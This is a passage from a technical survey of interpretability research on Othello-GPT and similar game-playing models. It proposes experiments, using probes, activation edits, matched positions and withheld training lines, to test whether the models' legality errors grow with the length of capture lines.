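They also tested whether the model's activations reveal an illegal move added to the game record. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A simpler detector, which needs no labelled examples, looks for moves that change the activations less than usual for that point in the game. It correctly ranks a legal move against an illegal move that captures nothing about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers could also sort these results by line length, but the detector could do better on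 long lines even if the model is no better at checking them, because a legal move that turns over six discs may change the activations more than one that turns over a single disc.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, measured accuracy at different points in the game. They used 1,000 games of random legal moves to test the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. Its top move was legal 95% of the time on average, but only 88% of the time after 15 moves. Accuracy was below average from about move 10 to move 30 and higher before and after, so it did not decline steadily over the game.

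Rohekar and colleagues suggest that memorised statistics may help the model at the start, when there are few possible sequences. They also note that the number of legal moves generally rises and then falls. The recovery late in the game may partly come from the score they used. In the example position, a random guess among the empty squares would be legal only 9% of the time, but near the end of a game most empty squares are legal. Top-1 accuracy could therefore improve even if the model got no better at recognising individual lines.

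These results cannot be carried over to the version trained on random games, which makes far fewer errors and saw this kind of game in training, but they show that the bias can go in either direction. If the championship model also misses fewer individual lines late in the game, an uncorrected comparison would make long lines look easier for it than they are, which could hide a weakness on those lines.

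### Isolating line length

The number of legal moves is another confound, and it changes with the stage of the game. *ChessArena* (2025), a testbed in which language models play chess, reports illegal-move rates by the number of pieces on the board and by the number of legal moves. The models made illegal moves 5.48% of the time with more than 24 pieces on the board and 1.60% with fewer than 12. The rate was 4.83% in positions with more than 30 legal moves and between 2% and 3% in the groups with fewer. Positions with more pieces tend to have more legal moves, so we can't tell from these separate tables which factor affects the error rate.

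The most direct solution is to compare moves within the same position. In the Othello example, C2 has a line of three and F3 a line of one. Because both are legal in the same position, they share the same move number, number of alternatives and history of forfeits. Researchers could collect many such pairs and look at the positions where the model misses exactly one of the two moves. If length doesn't matter and the other differences balance out, the model should miss the move with the longer line in about half of these positions. In 20 independent pairs, a split of 15 to 5 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

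The two lines in a pair can still differ in position and direction. Every line with k = 6 starts on the edge of the board, but only 38% of the possible patterns with k = 1 do, so the short line in each pair should also start on the edge. Lines of six also exist on only two diagonals, so it is worth matching diagonal lines with diagonal lines. Each added condition reduces the number of pairs, and few may remain for the longest lines.

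Regression uses more of the data. A logistic regression could model the log-odds of a miss as

a + b(k) + f(move number) + c × K + place + direction,

with a separate value b(k) for each length, so that the effect does not have to follow a straight line. The function f should be flexible too, since Rohekar and colleagues' results show accuracy falling and then rising again. A length with no misses causes a technical problem because its estimated b(k) runs off to minus infinity. Combining k = 5 with k = 6, or using a form of regression that penalises extreme estimates, would avoid this. Regression also can't make up for missing comparisons. If lines of six almost never occur before move 40, only the later part of the game can show how they compare with lines of one.

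It is better to fit the regression twice, first without training frequency and then with it. A model that learns patterns separately does worse on long lines because they are rarer, so adjusting for frequency would remove the effect the test is meant to detect. In the first fit, b(k) measures the whole difference between lengths that the other factors leave unexplained. The second fit adds the logarithm of the number of times each pattern occurred in training. If the differences between lengths then disappear, and common patterns have lower miss rates than rare ones of the same length, rarity is the likelier explanation. If the differences remain, the cause may be something about length itself, such as a procedure with too few steps for long lines.

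Researchers could estimate these counts from a million new games produced by the same random process, instead of replaying all 20 million training games. The estimates would be good for all but the rarest patterns.

A longer line depends on more squares, and the model may have misread any of them. No choice of pairs can remove this difference, even when the pairs are matched for frequency, place and direction.

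## Separating a misread board from a misapplied rule

An illegal move looks the same whether the model misapplied the legality rule or applied it correctly to a misread board. A long line can cause either error, since missing a long capture earlier in the game leaves up to k squares on the model's board with the wrong colour.

Suppose Black plays C2 in the example position, which turns C3, C4 and C5 black. The board on the left shows the correct result, and the one on the right shows what a model would have if it recorded the new disc but overlooked the capture.

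```
    Correct board             Capture overlooked
    A B C D E F G H           A B C D E F G H
 1  . . . . . . . .        1  . . . . . . . .
 2  . . x . . . . .        2  . . x . . . . .
 3  . . x x . . . .        3  . . o x . . . .
 4  . . x o o o . .        4  . . o o o o . .
 5  . . x x o . . .        5  . . o x o . . .
 6  . . x . . . . .        6  . . x . . . . .
 7  . . . . . . . .        7  . . . . . . . .
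 8  . . . . . . . .        8  . . . . . . . .
```

It is White's turn, with eight legal moves. A model that applied the rule perfectly to the right-hand board would miss four of them (B2, B4, B5 and B6) and allow five illegal ones (C1, C7, E2, E3 and E6).

All nine errors come from one overlooked capture of three discs, but a test stratified by line length would assign them to other lengths. The missed moves have lines of one or two discs, so they would count as errors on short lines. C1 and C7 lie at the ends of a run of five black discs, so they would count as false alarms on long runs.

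A single misread board could explain several of the model's mistakes in a position. To test for this, researchers could recompute the legal moves with each past capture left out in turn, and check whether any of the resulting boards reproduces all of those mistakes. A match would suggest that the model misread the board rather than misapplied the rule. Finding no match would not rule out a misread board, because the model might have missed several captures or only part of one.

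### The argument from a misremembered board

A commenter on *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a LessWrong post about Li and colleagues' paper, argued that Othello-GPT's errors might all come from misreading the board. The commenter, who had worked on a GPT-2 model that learned chess from lists of moves, compared the task to blindfold chess. A transformer has to reconstruct the board from scratch for every prediction, and if it makes a mistake, it can choose a move that is legal on the reconstructed board but not on the real one. A model that had learned the rules perfectly could therefore still have an error rate of 0.01%. Because the reconstruction is so awkward, the commenter took such a low rate as strong evidence that the model had learned the rules very well.

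The first half of this argument is right, so a count of illegal moves can't by itself show that the legality check is at fault. But the argument doesn't show that tracking is the cause. It also treats tracking as a matter of memory, when turning over captured discs is itself one of the rules and requires the same search for capture lines as the legality check. A model that had learned captures pattern by pattern would also miss some captures when updating the board, and these errors would look like misread boards. Tracing an error to tracking therefore rules out the legality check as its source, but it doesn't show that the model uses a general rule.

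Some work on chess defines errors in a way that doesn't separate a misread board from a misapplied rule. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) sorts the errors that language models make in chess commentary, and defines legality errors as failures to track the board from move to move. One of the training methods it tests produced more illegal sequences than the untuned model, even though fine-tuning reduced mistakes about what was on the board. Under that definition, the increase means the model got worse at tracking the board, but getting worse at applying the rules for moving pieces could also have caused it.

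### Reading the line with a probe

The most direct remedy is to use a probe to read the squares of each line from the model's activations, and to calculate the miss rate only for lines where every reading is correct. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-line moves | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Probe reads every square of the line correctly | 9,800 | 9,600 |
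| Misses among these | 49 (0.5%) | 48 (0.5%) |
| Probe misreads at least one square | 200 | 400 |
| Misses among these | 51 (26%) | 152 (38%) |
| Overall miss rate | 1.0% | 2.0% |

At k = 5 the model misses 200 moves, or 2%. It misses 0.5% of lines even when the board seems to be right, and the legality check would presumably also have failed on 0.5% of the 400 misread lines, or two more. The legality check therefore accounts for about 50 misses (0.5%) and tracking for the other 150 (1.5%). The same calculation for k = 1 gives 0.5% for each. The overall miss rate doubles between one disc and five, and all of the increase comes from tracking.

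The split can only be as accurate as the probe. Cao and colleagues trained one that reads 99.4% of squares correctly from Othello-GPT's activations after layer 5. If its errors were independent, it would read all three squares of a one-disc line correctly 98% of the time and all seven squares of a five-disc line 96% of the time, as in the table. Its error rate of 0.6% per square is about sixty times the model's top-1 error rate, so most misread squares can't be leading to an illegal first choice. Many of them won't affect that choice, and in other cases the probe may be wrong about a square that the model represents correctly.

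If the probe is wrong about a colour that the model has right, the estimates change little. Even if this happened in 300 of the 400 misread lines at k = 5, the calculation might assign only one or two legality misses to the wrong cause. The estimates change much more when the probe fails to detect a colour error in the model. Suppose that in 40 of the 9,600 apparently correct lines, the legality check used a wrong colour that the probe didn't detect, and the model missed the move as a result. The legality part would then fall from 0.5% to less than 0.1%. If such cases were more common on long lines, they would look like a length effect in the legality check.

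The model could make an error even when a late-layer probe reads the board correctly, because the model's reading of the board improves from layer to layer. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes were 90.9% accurate at the first layer they tested and 99.6% accurate at the seventh. A late-layer probe could therefore read a colour that the model corrected only after it had checked the move.

A misread board is especially hard to separate from a misapplied rule late in the game, when long lines should be most common. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate near the end of the game, and could not tell whether the model struggles to track the board at that stage or no longer needs to. They also repeated their comparison of the layers at which the board and the legal moves emerge, this time requiring only the squares that make each legal move playable instead of all 64. Late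 in the game, the legal moves still sometimes emerged before those squares. When that happens, a correct reading of the line from a later layer gives little evidence of how the model found the move.

Probe accuracy may also depend on length directly. Empty squares are easier to read than colours. After the first attention layer, Nanda and colleagues could already separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Every capture line has exactly one empty square, so discs make up two-thirds of a one-disc line and seven-eighths of a six-disc line. Even a probe that read all discs equally well would be less accurate per square on the longer line. Researchers should report the probe's accuracy by line length, place and move number before using it to divide the errors into misread boards and misapplied rules.

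The closest published measurement of the split is in chess. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, an attacker chooses legal moves that make a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible, and keeps going until the model replies with an illegal move. The researchers then checked whether the reply would have been legal on the board that the probe read. Across 24 models, this was true of between 2.3% and 57.5% of the illegal moves, and of less than 20% for every model trained on at least 8 million games. (One sentence in the text describes the ratio the other way round, but the table's caption and the researchers' argument both support this reading.)

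Taken at face value, this means a misread board explains only a minority of the better-trained models' errors, even when the attacker is trying to cause misreadings. The researchers instead conclude that the probe and the move prediction have little connection. At the last layer, the changes in activation that would most improve the probe's reading are almost unrelated to those that would most improve the predicted move. But a model may have finished using the board by then, so a probe at an earlier layer might give a different result. There is better evidence that the probes for Othello-GPT are relevant, because editing the board they read changes the model's moves.

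### Giving the model the board

Researchers could also remove the need for tracking by training the same eight-layer transformer on positions instead of move lists, with one input per square marked "mine", "yours" or "empty", and asking it for the legal moves. Any remaining length effect would have to come from the legality check. The LessWrong commenter predicted that a network trained to choose moves from the full board would get much closer to zero illegal moves, failing only in very strange cases.

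But this would be a different model. It could use all eight layers to check legality, while Othello-GPT must also use them to track the board, so the new model might learn a general procedure even if Othello-GPT had learned separate patterns. A flat error curve would show that a network of this size can learn to check all lengths equally well, but not that Othello-GPT has done so. A rising curve would be more informative, because tracking errors could not explain it.

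A fair comparison with Othello-GPT needs a transformer with a separately learned vector for each square, which has to learn that a line on row 2 works like a line on row 7. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every square, so it treats different parts of the board alike, edge effects aside, before any training. The transformer's training positions should come from the same kind of random games as Othello-GPT's, so that each pattern is equally common in both training sets.

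The commenter's chess team concluded that they should have trained on both the moves and the full position at each turn. An Othello model trained this way would be closer to the original, but it might still partly track the board itself and rely on its own version when that differed from the position it was given.

Language models that comment on chess games provide a loose parallel. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) reports that tools for querying the position and checking whether moves are legal removed most low-level errors, such as pieces on the wrong squares. The remaining errors were mainly about tactics. The result covers both kinds of tool together, so it doesn't show how many of the illegal moves came from a misread board.

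### Scoring the last capture

A third approach measures board tracking separately. After each move that captures along a single line, a probe reads the discs that should have changed colour, and researchers sort its errors by the number of discs flipped, k. If the error rate per disc rises with k, long captures are harder to track.

Cao and colleagues have done something close to this for k = 1. They collected 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc and paired each with another legal move in the same position that leaves that disc alone. They compared the probe's readings of the disc after the two moves. The readings differed by 13.98 logits on average, a factor of about a million in the odds that the disc belongs to one player rather than the other. The model's activations therefore clearly reflect one-disc captures.

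Extending the experiment to long captures would be harder because neither the disc placed by the alternative move nor any disc it turns over may share a row, column or diagonal with a captured disc. Only 3,194 of 4,000 one-disc captures had such an alternative, and very few moves would qualify with five captured discs in a line. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe that identifies which discs the last move turned over, without needing paired moves. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false flips, peaked at 97.1 out of 100, but they give one score per layer and none by capture length.

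Looking only at the last capture also leaves out older mistakes. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* suggests, as a rough approximation, that the attention layers copy each disc's colour from earlier moves. If so, the model could keep the wrong colour for many turns after overlooking a capture. Even with a good measure of tracking errors, researchers still need to find out how many lead to an illegal or missed move.

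### A game in which only long captures differ

*MetaOthello* includes a variant, NoMidFlip, that differs from ordinary Othello only in how it treats long captures. The starting board and legality rule are the same, but a capture flips only the two outermost discs of the line. When k is 1 or 2, that is the whole line, so the two games agree. When k is 3 or more, the k − 2 discs in between keep their colour. If Black plays C2 in the example, C3 and C5 turn black but C4 stays white.

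The researchers trained one eight-layer model per variant, each on 20 million games, and measured the α score, on which 1 is a perfect prediction. The ordinary Othello model averaged 0.995 (±0.002) and the NoMidFlip model 0.988 (±0.003), so NoMidFlip's shortfall was more than twice as large. With only one training run per model, some of the gap could be chance, but probably not much of it. Another model, trained on ordinary Othello with the square names scrambled, scored 0.994. An untrained network has no information about the names, so this is almost a second run of the ordinary game. A single model trained on both games also did worse at NoMidFlip, scoring 0.983 against 0.991 for ordinary Othello.

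Both games have long captures, but NoMidFlip adds an exception to them. The model has to find both ends of the line and leave the middle alone, which could be harder even for a model that followed a single captured run perfectly at any length. Errors on long captures in NoMidFlip therefore don't necessarily show that longer captures are harder to track.

The exception also affects later positions, because discs that keep their colour break up what would have been uniform runs. Those positions will probably have a different mix of line lengths and a different number of legal moves. The number of legal moves affects the α score through its baseline, a uniform guess over 65 options. That guess diverges from the truth by ln(65/5) ≈ 2.56 when five moves are legal, but by only ln(65/15) ≈ 1.47 when fifteen are. The same mismatch therefore lowers α by about 75% more in the second case. *MetaOthello*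 breaks the scores down by move number but not by line length, so readers can't check how much of the gap comes from positions that follow long captures.

A fairer comparison would start with games in which nobody has yet captured a line of three or more. The two variants have identical boards up to that point. If the NoMidFlip model already scored lower there, long captures earlier in the game could not be the reason. If the gap appeared only after the first long capture, the likely cause would be how the model handles such captures, but it would still be unclear whether the length or the exception caused the difficulty.

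The model trained on both games provides more specific evidence. Many move lists are legal in both games but lead to different boards. For each square, the researchers calculated how often its contents differ between the games after such a list. They also trained separate probes for the two games and measured how far apart the probes' directions for that square were in the model's activations. The directions were further apart for squares whose contents differed more often, and this frequency explained 35% of the variation in distance at layer 5 and 95% at layer 8. Part of layer 4 also adds a signal that distinguishes the games, which is strong on squares where the boards differ (2.16 on average) and near zero elsewhere.

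The games first diverge when someone captures a line of three or more, so the model must have some information about long captures and, broadly, about which discs they affect. This is good evidence that the model can track more than short captures, but much weaker evidence that it uses a general procedure, because separate detectors for the common long captures would produce the same kind of signal.

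The correlation also confounds line length with board position. A disc can be in the middle of a captured line of three only if the line extends at least two squares beyond it on both sides. This is impossible for the 16 squares in the board's four 2×2 corners, so the games can disagree there only because of earlier differences. A model that represented the corners and the centre differently for some other reason could show part of the same correlation. To test for a length effect, researchers would need to compare the same square after captures of different lengths.

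## Constructed positions with long or rare lines

Long lines are probably rare in ordinary games and occur mostly near the end. Researchers can avoid both problems by constructing the cases they want. They can search for a legal sequence of moves that leads to a chosen line, edit the line into the model's internal board, keep such lines out of the training games, or use a board large enough for lines of more than six discs.

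The rule must still determine which moves are legal in a constructed position. This is usually easy to ensure, because legality depends only on the board and whose turn it is, even on boards that no game could produce. It is harder to ensure that a failure comes from the line itself and not from an unusual input that causes errors across the whole board. One check is to test moves with short lines in the same position. If the model gets those wrong too, its failure on the long line is weak evidence about the effect of length.

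### Two games, one disc apart

The boards below come from two four-move games with the same moves, except that White plays C3 and C5 in the opposite order. The boards differ only at D4, and it is Black's turn on both.

```
    C4, C3, E6, C5            C4, C5, E6, C3
    A B C D E F G H           A B C D E F G H
 1  . . . . . . . .        1  . . . . . . . .
 2  . . . . . . . .        2  . . . . . . . .
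 3  . . o . . . . .        3  . . o . . . . .
 4  . . o o x . . .        4  . . o x x . . .
 5  . . o x x . . .        5  . . o x x . . .
 6  . . . . x . . .        6  . . . . x . . .
 7  . . . . . . . .        7  . . . . . . . .
 8  . . . . . . . .        8  . . . . . . . .
```

Black can play D3 only on the left board, where it captures D4. On the right board, D4 is already black, so D3 captures nothing. Black can play B6 only on the right board, where it captures C5 because the black disc on D4 closes the line. On the left board, the line from B6 runs through white discs on C5 and D4 to an empty square, so B6 captures nothing. Black's other four legal moves (B2, B3, B4 and B5) are the same on both boards. Each board therefore has five legal moves, and a perfect model gives each a probability of one fifth.

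To pass, a model must accept D3 after one list and reject it after the other. The heuristic "allow any empty square next to an opposing disc" accepts it both times. A model that only recorded which squares each player had used would also fail, because that record is the same in both games.

The same pair of boards can isolate the effect of line length. Black can play B4 on both, but the line has two white discs on the left board and one on the right board. The starting square, direction, move number and number of legal moves are the same, a much closer match than ordinary games are likely to provide.

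Changing one disc's colour breaks a long line only if that disc is the first one captured or the closing disc. Li and colleagues saw this pattern in Othello-GPT when they changed one square at a time on its internal board and measured how much the probability of its chosen move fell. When the move captured several discs in a line, only the first of those captured discs appeared to matter.

The illegal move in each pair should be illegal for both players. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can distinguish moves that capture nothing from moves that would have been legal for the other player, so a test that mixed them might measure two kinds of failure. When D3 and B6 are illegal for Black in the example, they are also illegal for White, so losing track of whose turn it was would not explain why a model allowed them.

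Pairs with long lines are harder to find by hand, but a program can start from a random game that contains the line and try swapping two moves by the same player. A 40-move game without forfeits has 380 such swaps. Many will make a later move illegal or change several discs, so the program has to replay each one and keep only those that change just the intended disc. If random games don't contain the line, the program can play both sides, choosing at each turn the legal move that brings the board closest to the target.

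*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* steers chess games in a different way, using the model's own predictions. One attacker always plays the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Against a model trained on 10 million random games to predict the next move, it forced an illegal move 97.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for an attacker that played random legal moves. This method is good for proving that a model sometimes breaks the rules, but it would distort a measurement of error by line length because it selects positions where the model is already close to failing. A fair search should use only the board, and should finish before anyone sees the model's predictions.

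### Legal games that look unusual

A legal list of moves can differ greatly from the games a model was trained on. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested how much this matters for the two Othello-GPT models that Li and colleagues released. As each model played, the researchers replaced its move, with some probability at each turn, with either a random legal move or the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability. The table gives the share of games in which the model made no illegal move.

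| Training games | Replacement | 0% of moves | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | Random | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Championship | Least likely | 100% | 70% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 100% | 99% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Random | Least likely | 100% | 98% | 99% | 96% | 97% |

At a replacement rate of 1%, only about 45% of 60-move games would contain a replacement. Since 34% of the championship model's games failed under random replacement, a single unexpected move was probably enough to cause failure in most of the games that had one. The model's perfect score without replacements is also less impressive than it looks. With an error rate of 5.17% on held-out human games, it would complete a 60-move game without an error only about 4% of the time if its errors were independent. It presumably does better when it chooses every move because its own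 choices keep it in familiar positions.

The random-trained model is far more robust, but its training games consist entirely of random legal moves, so the replacements are hardly unusual for it. The contrast between the two models is therefore good evidence that unfamiliar games can make a model fail, but weaker evidence that the random-trained model would handle games unlike its own training data. The results also do not show whether the championship model tracked the board incorrectly or misapplied the rule, or whether its errors involved long lines. The random-trained model is the safer choice for a test of line length, since it should at least handle the rest of a constructed position.

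Vafa and colleagues also compared a model's predictions after different move lists that lead to the same board. For example, a model should allow the same continuations after C4, C3, D3 as after D3, C3, C4. They sampled 30 continuations that the model allowed after one list, and counted a failure if it gave any move in them a probability below 1% after the other. The random-trained model scored 0.98 out of 1 and the championship model 0.00. A model that missed the same long line after both lists would still pass, because the test measures consistency rather than accuracy.

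In their companion test, the two lists lead to different boards, so the model should allow different continuations. The random-trained model recovered essentially all the true differences, while the championship model recovered 27%. But the researchers drew the boards at random from games of equal length, so most pairs probably differed on many squares. Boards that differ by one disc at the end of a long line would be a much harder test.

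A follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examined what models carry over to a new task. The researchers fine-tuned models on small datasets in which each state, such as an Othello board, had an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. A model that organises games by board should give the same label to any two move lists that lead to the same board, and should not systematically treat different boards as the same. In Othello, the models instead tended to generalise according to which next moves were legal.

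The matched pairs above avoid this problem because their sets of legal moves differ, but it is a reason to test models on the task they already perform. If researchers fine-tuned Othello-GPT to report the length of a line and it failed, it might still check long lines correctly when it predicts moves.

### Editing the internal board

Researchers can also keep the move list fixed and change the board that the model computed from it. They start with any partial game, edit the model's activations until a probe decodes the board they want, and compare the model's predictions with the legal moves on that board.

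Li and colleagues did this by changing one disc at a time. They measured the mismatch L between the probe's reading and the target board, then repeatedly adjusted the activation vector x to reduce it:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where α sets the size of each step. They got the best results by editing the activations at the last move from the fourth layer onward and repeating the edit at every later layer. In one example, the model restored the disc's original colour in the layer after the first edit, but stopped doing so after further edits.

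Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated adjustments with a single addition at each layer, x′ = x + αv, where v is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square. The table gives the average number of errors per position, measured with the top-K score described earlier, where K is now the number of legal moves on the edited board.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
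|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, change a colour, 1,000 reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, change a colour, 1,000 unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, change a colour with the linear method | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erase a disc with the non-linear method | 2.73 | 0.11 |

No legal game can produce the unreachable boards, so they were not in the model's training data. The model made no more errors on them than on reachable boards, which suggests that unreachable boards are not harder in themselves. However, neither team reports results by line length, and even an average as low as 0.06 does not rule out a serious weakness on long lines. If one edited board in 50 had a move that depended on a line of five or six, and the model missed it every time, the average would rise by only 0.04, even with each miss counted as two errors.

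One edit can create a long line if the run of opposing discs is already there. In the example position from earlier sections, Black cannot play B4 because G4 is empty. If researchers edit G4 from "empty" to "mine", B4 becomes legal through a line of four, and no other move changes. The new board has 11 discs with Black to move, which is impossible after six moves, but the rule still makes B4 legal. Researchers could do the same for runs of one to six discs. Each test would edit one square, so any damage from the edit itself should not grow with line length.

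Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* reports near-ideal results from edits at a single layer that fill an empty square, even though in training a square outside the centre is always empty unless it appears in the move list. Baldwin trained a new copy of the network on 5 million random games, and it predicted legal moves in 99.8% of positions.

Editing one square can also change how the model represents others. When Baldwin changed the disc on A1 from white to black, the legal moves should have stayed the same, but the model gave B4 a probability that was much too low. A probe showed that the edit had also turned B2 black in the model's representation, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlap. The prediction was right for the board the model now represented, but without this check it would have been mistaken for a failure of the legality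 rule.

Spillover is a particular problem for long lines built from scratch, since a line of six involves eight squares. Baldwin considers local edits to ten or more discs infeasible and instead overwrites the whole board. A linear probe turns an activation vector into a reading of all 64 squares, so Baldwin uses the probe's approximate inverse to turn a desired reading into an activation vector, which replaces the model's own. In about 28,000 tests with boards from other games, the overwrite worked best after layers 4 and 5. In the example Baldwin shows, the model clearly separated legal from illegal moves, although the probabilities were uneven.

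The overwrite is imperfect partly because later attention layers still use activations from the original moves. If it is made in too early a layer, the model largely rebuilds the original board. If it is made in too late a layer, the new activations lack information the model needs to find the legal moves. Li and colleagues similarly found that edits in the deepest layers change the represented board but leave the model too little computation to act on it.

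Late edits could create a false length effect. Suppose the model finds lines by a general procedure that needs more layers for longer lines. An edit after layer 6 might then leave enough layers for a line of one disc but too few for a line of five, even though the model handles both in an ordinary game. Researchers should repeat the test with edits at several layers. They should also probe the whole board again after each edit, and discard cases in which any other square has changed or the model has undone the edit.

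### Keeping lines out of the training games

The most direct test of whether a model can handle lines it has never seen is to withhold a class of lines from training. The test games are ordinary move lists, so the experiment does not involve editing the model's activations, but it requires training a new model.

Li and colleagues' skewed training set withheld one of the four opening moves rather than a line, so the model's error rate of only 0.02% is not a precedent for withholding lines. Suppose the missing opening was C4 (by symmetry, the same argument applies to the others). Games that begin D3, C3, C4 were still available, and they reach the same board as C4, C3, D3. If C5, C6 and F4 follow, the result is the familiar example position, in which Black can play C2 through a line of three. Even the line that makes C4 legal on the first move still occurs in these games, when Black plays C4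 on move 3.

Most other patterns can also arise from the remaining openings, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the training and test games may share boards.

Baldwin changed the mix of positions more drastically by training a model on games in which the players favoured moves near one corner of the board, chosen at random for each game. They played their preferred move 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. The model predicted legal moves 99.8% of the time on similar games and 98.6% on ordinary random games, so its error rate rose sevenfold, from 0.2% to 1.4%. This shows that the model does worse on unfamiliar games, but the two kinds of game differ in many ways besides how often each line occurs.

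Withholding lines of five or six by deleting every game in which someone captures one would make the test unfair. The remaining games would still contain positions where such a capture was available, but nobody would ever make it. They would look like games played under a different rule that limits captures to four discs in a line, so a model that rejected longer lines would have learned its training data correctly.

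Deleting every game in which such a capture is merely available would also remove the moves that set up those captures, and the model might learn to treat those moves as illegal.

A better approach is to keep the positions where a withheld line is available but never let the players use it, and to switch off the training signal for the model's next prediction there. Training would then neither reward nor penalise the model for allowing the withheld move. If a player had no other legal move, the game would stop. The test games should follow the same restriction until the move being tested, so that the model never has to track the board through an unfamiliar capture.

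Lines of five or six account for 116 of the 960 playable patterns. Withholding all of them from training tests whether the model can handle lines longer than any it was trained on, but a failure would be hard to interpret, because training only on lines of up to four does not require a network to develop a procedure with enough steps for six.

Withholding lines by place avoids this problem. Researchers could withhold all 21 patterns that run down column C, which are one to six discs long, while keeping the upward lines in that column and the downward lines everywhere else. The model would still have seen lines of every length. The lines that run up column F would be a good control because they are the same patterns rotated by a half turn. If the model accepted the upward lines in column F but missed the downward lines in column C, line length and the difficulty of tracking the squares would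 be unlikely explanations.

Evidence from chess suggests that new kinds of position do not necessarily cause illegal moves. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that a 270-million-parameter model consistently chose valid moves in situations very different from its training data. But checking whether the chosen move is valid is as lenient as measuring top-1 error, so an Othello test should score the withheld move itself.

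### Boards larger than 8×8

On a board with n squares per side, a capture line can contain up to n − 2 discs, so a 10×10 board allows lines of eight and a 20×20 board lines of 18. A model trained on ordinary Othello cannot have seen lines this long, but the capture rule applies to them unchanged.

Othello-GPT cannot be tested on a larger board, because its vocabulary has one token for each of the 60 playable squares. The added squares would need new tokens that the model had never learned, and it would fail on them whether or not it used a rule. The test requires a network that works on boards of any size.

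Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Train on Small, Play the Large*, built a network to play Othello well. They represented the board as a graph in which each square exchanges information with the squares above, below, left and right. They trained the network on boards from 5×5 to 8×8 and had it play on boards of up to 20×20. On the large board, it won 84% of games against AlphaZero, a game-playing program that they had trained on that board for ten times as long.

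These results don't measure legality errors, because the network only guides a search through possible moves and the surrounding program supplies the rules. The network could therefore be wrong about which moves are legal and still never play an illegal one.

A smaller experiment in the same work comes closer to testing line length. Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv constructed boards from 6×6 to 350×350 on which a move in the top-left corner captures every opposing disc in the first column, while a move in the bottom-right corner captures nothing. With a few exceptions, the network's internal representations of the two moves were clearly separate at every size.

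The network can't have done this by following the column to its end. It has three rounds of information exchange, so a square can receive information along the grid from at most three squares away, which is just far enough to reach the closing disc of a horizontal or vertical line with k = 2. Diagonal neighbours have no direct connection, so even a diagonal line with k = 1 is out of reach. Information can travel farther only through an extra node linked to every square, which pools information from the whole board without recording which square it came from. A simpler cue could distinguish the two corners, such as whether an opposing disc is next to them. A fairer comparison would use the same corner on two boards that differ only in the closing disc at the far end of the column.

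A network for this test also needs enough rounds of computation to reach the end of the longest line. One option is to apply the same layer repeatedly, with more repetitions on larger boards. Another is to train an ordinary transformer on 10×10 games but withhold lines of seven and eight, so that every square appears in training and only the longest lines are new.

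## What neurons do with lines of different length

No published work appears to sort Othello-GPT's neurons by the length of the lines they respond to, but several projects have shown which squares individual neurons respond to. The model has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 2,048 neurons each. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector and, if the sum is high enough, adds its own fixed vector to the activation vector. Researchers compare the neuron's input weights and its fixed vector with a probe's directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" to see what activates the neuron and what it changes.

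### A shortcut for captures

The best-documented neuron in board tracking is L1N421, number 421 in layer 1. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from the project behind the 2024 interim report, traces how it works. L1N421 is active when a player has just played on A4, an edge square, and the next two squares inward, B4 and C4, both hold discs. It pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". Its activation doesn't need to depend on whether D4 is occupied, because D4 is a centre square and always holds a disc.

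L1N421's activation doesn't depend on the colours of the discs, so it doesn't show whether A4 captured anything along this line. The neuron was active in 44 of 50 games. In seven of those, B4 or C4 should have stayed "mine", and the model reached the right colour later, though always by layer 4. In the other six games B4 or C4 was empty, and the neuron stayed inactive. Cao and colleagues describe L1N421 as part of a circuit for the capture rule, but on this evidence it is a heuristic that is right about five times in six.

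The same guess covers several line lengths. If A4 captures two or three discs, B4, C4 and D4 all become "yours". If it captures one, B4 and C4 are "yours" but D4 may not be. If it captures four or more, the guess is right for the first three, but the neuron does not affect the rest, so the model must get their colours some other way. The far end of a long capture might therefore be harder to track, but nobody has shown that it has less support from other neurons. Even at C4, in the one position the case study traced, this shortcut explained only 20–25% of the change in the model's reading between layers 0 and 1.

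The NoMidFlip variant in *MetaOthello* would make a good comparison because a capture of three leaves the middle disc unchanged, so pushing all three squares towards "yours" would be wrong. If a model trained on NoMidFlip had a similar neuron, its effect on C4 would show whether the shortcut itself accounts for the exception or later layers correct the error.

### Flipping rules sorted by length

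In a 2025 bachelor's thesis, the researcher looked for neurons that match more exact rules. Each rule described a capture line by its end square, its direction and the number of discs to flip, n, from 1 to 6. The end square is the one holding the closing disc, not the square being played. For each rule, the researcher used 10,000 games to compare every neuron's average activation when the rule applied with its average when it did not. A difference above 0.17 counted as a match. Most rules matched few or no neurons, but some matched many, especially in later layers.

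Judging by its weights, one matching neuron, L1N1411, seems to respond to lines of several lengths in one place on the board. In the square names used here, it responds when a new disc on F6, G7 or H8 traps a diagonal run that ends at C3. Those lines have two, three and four discs, which are the only lengths possible in play for that end square and direction. A line of one would require a move on E5, a centre square that is occupied from the start.

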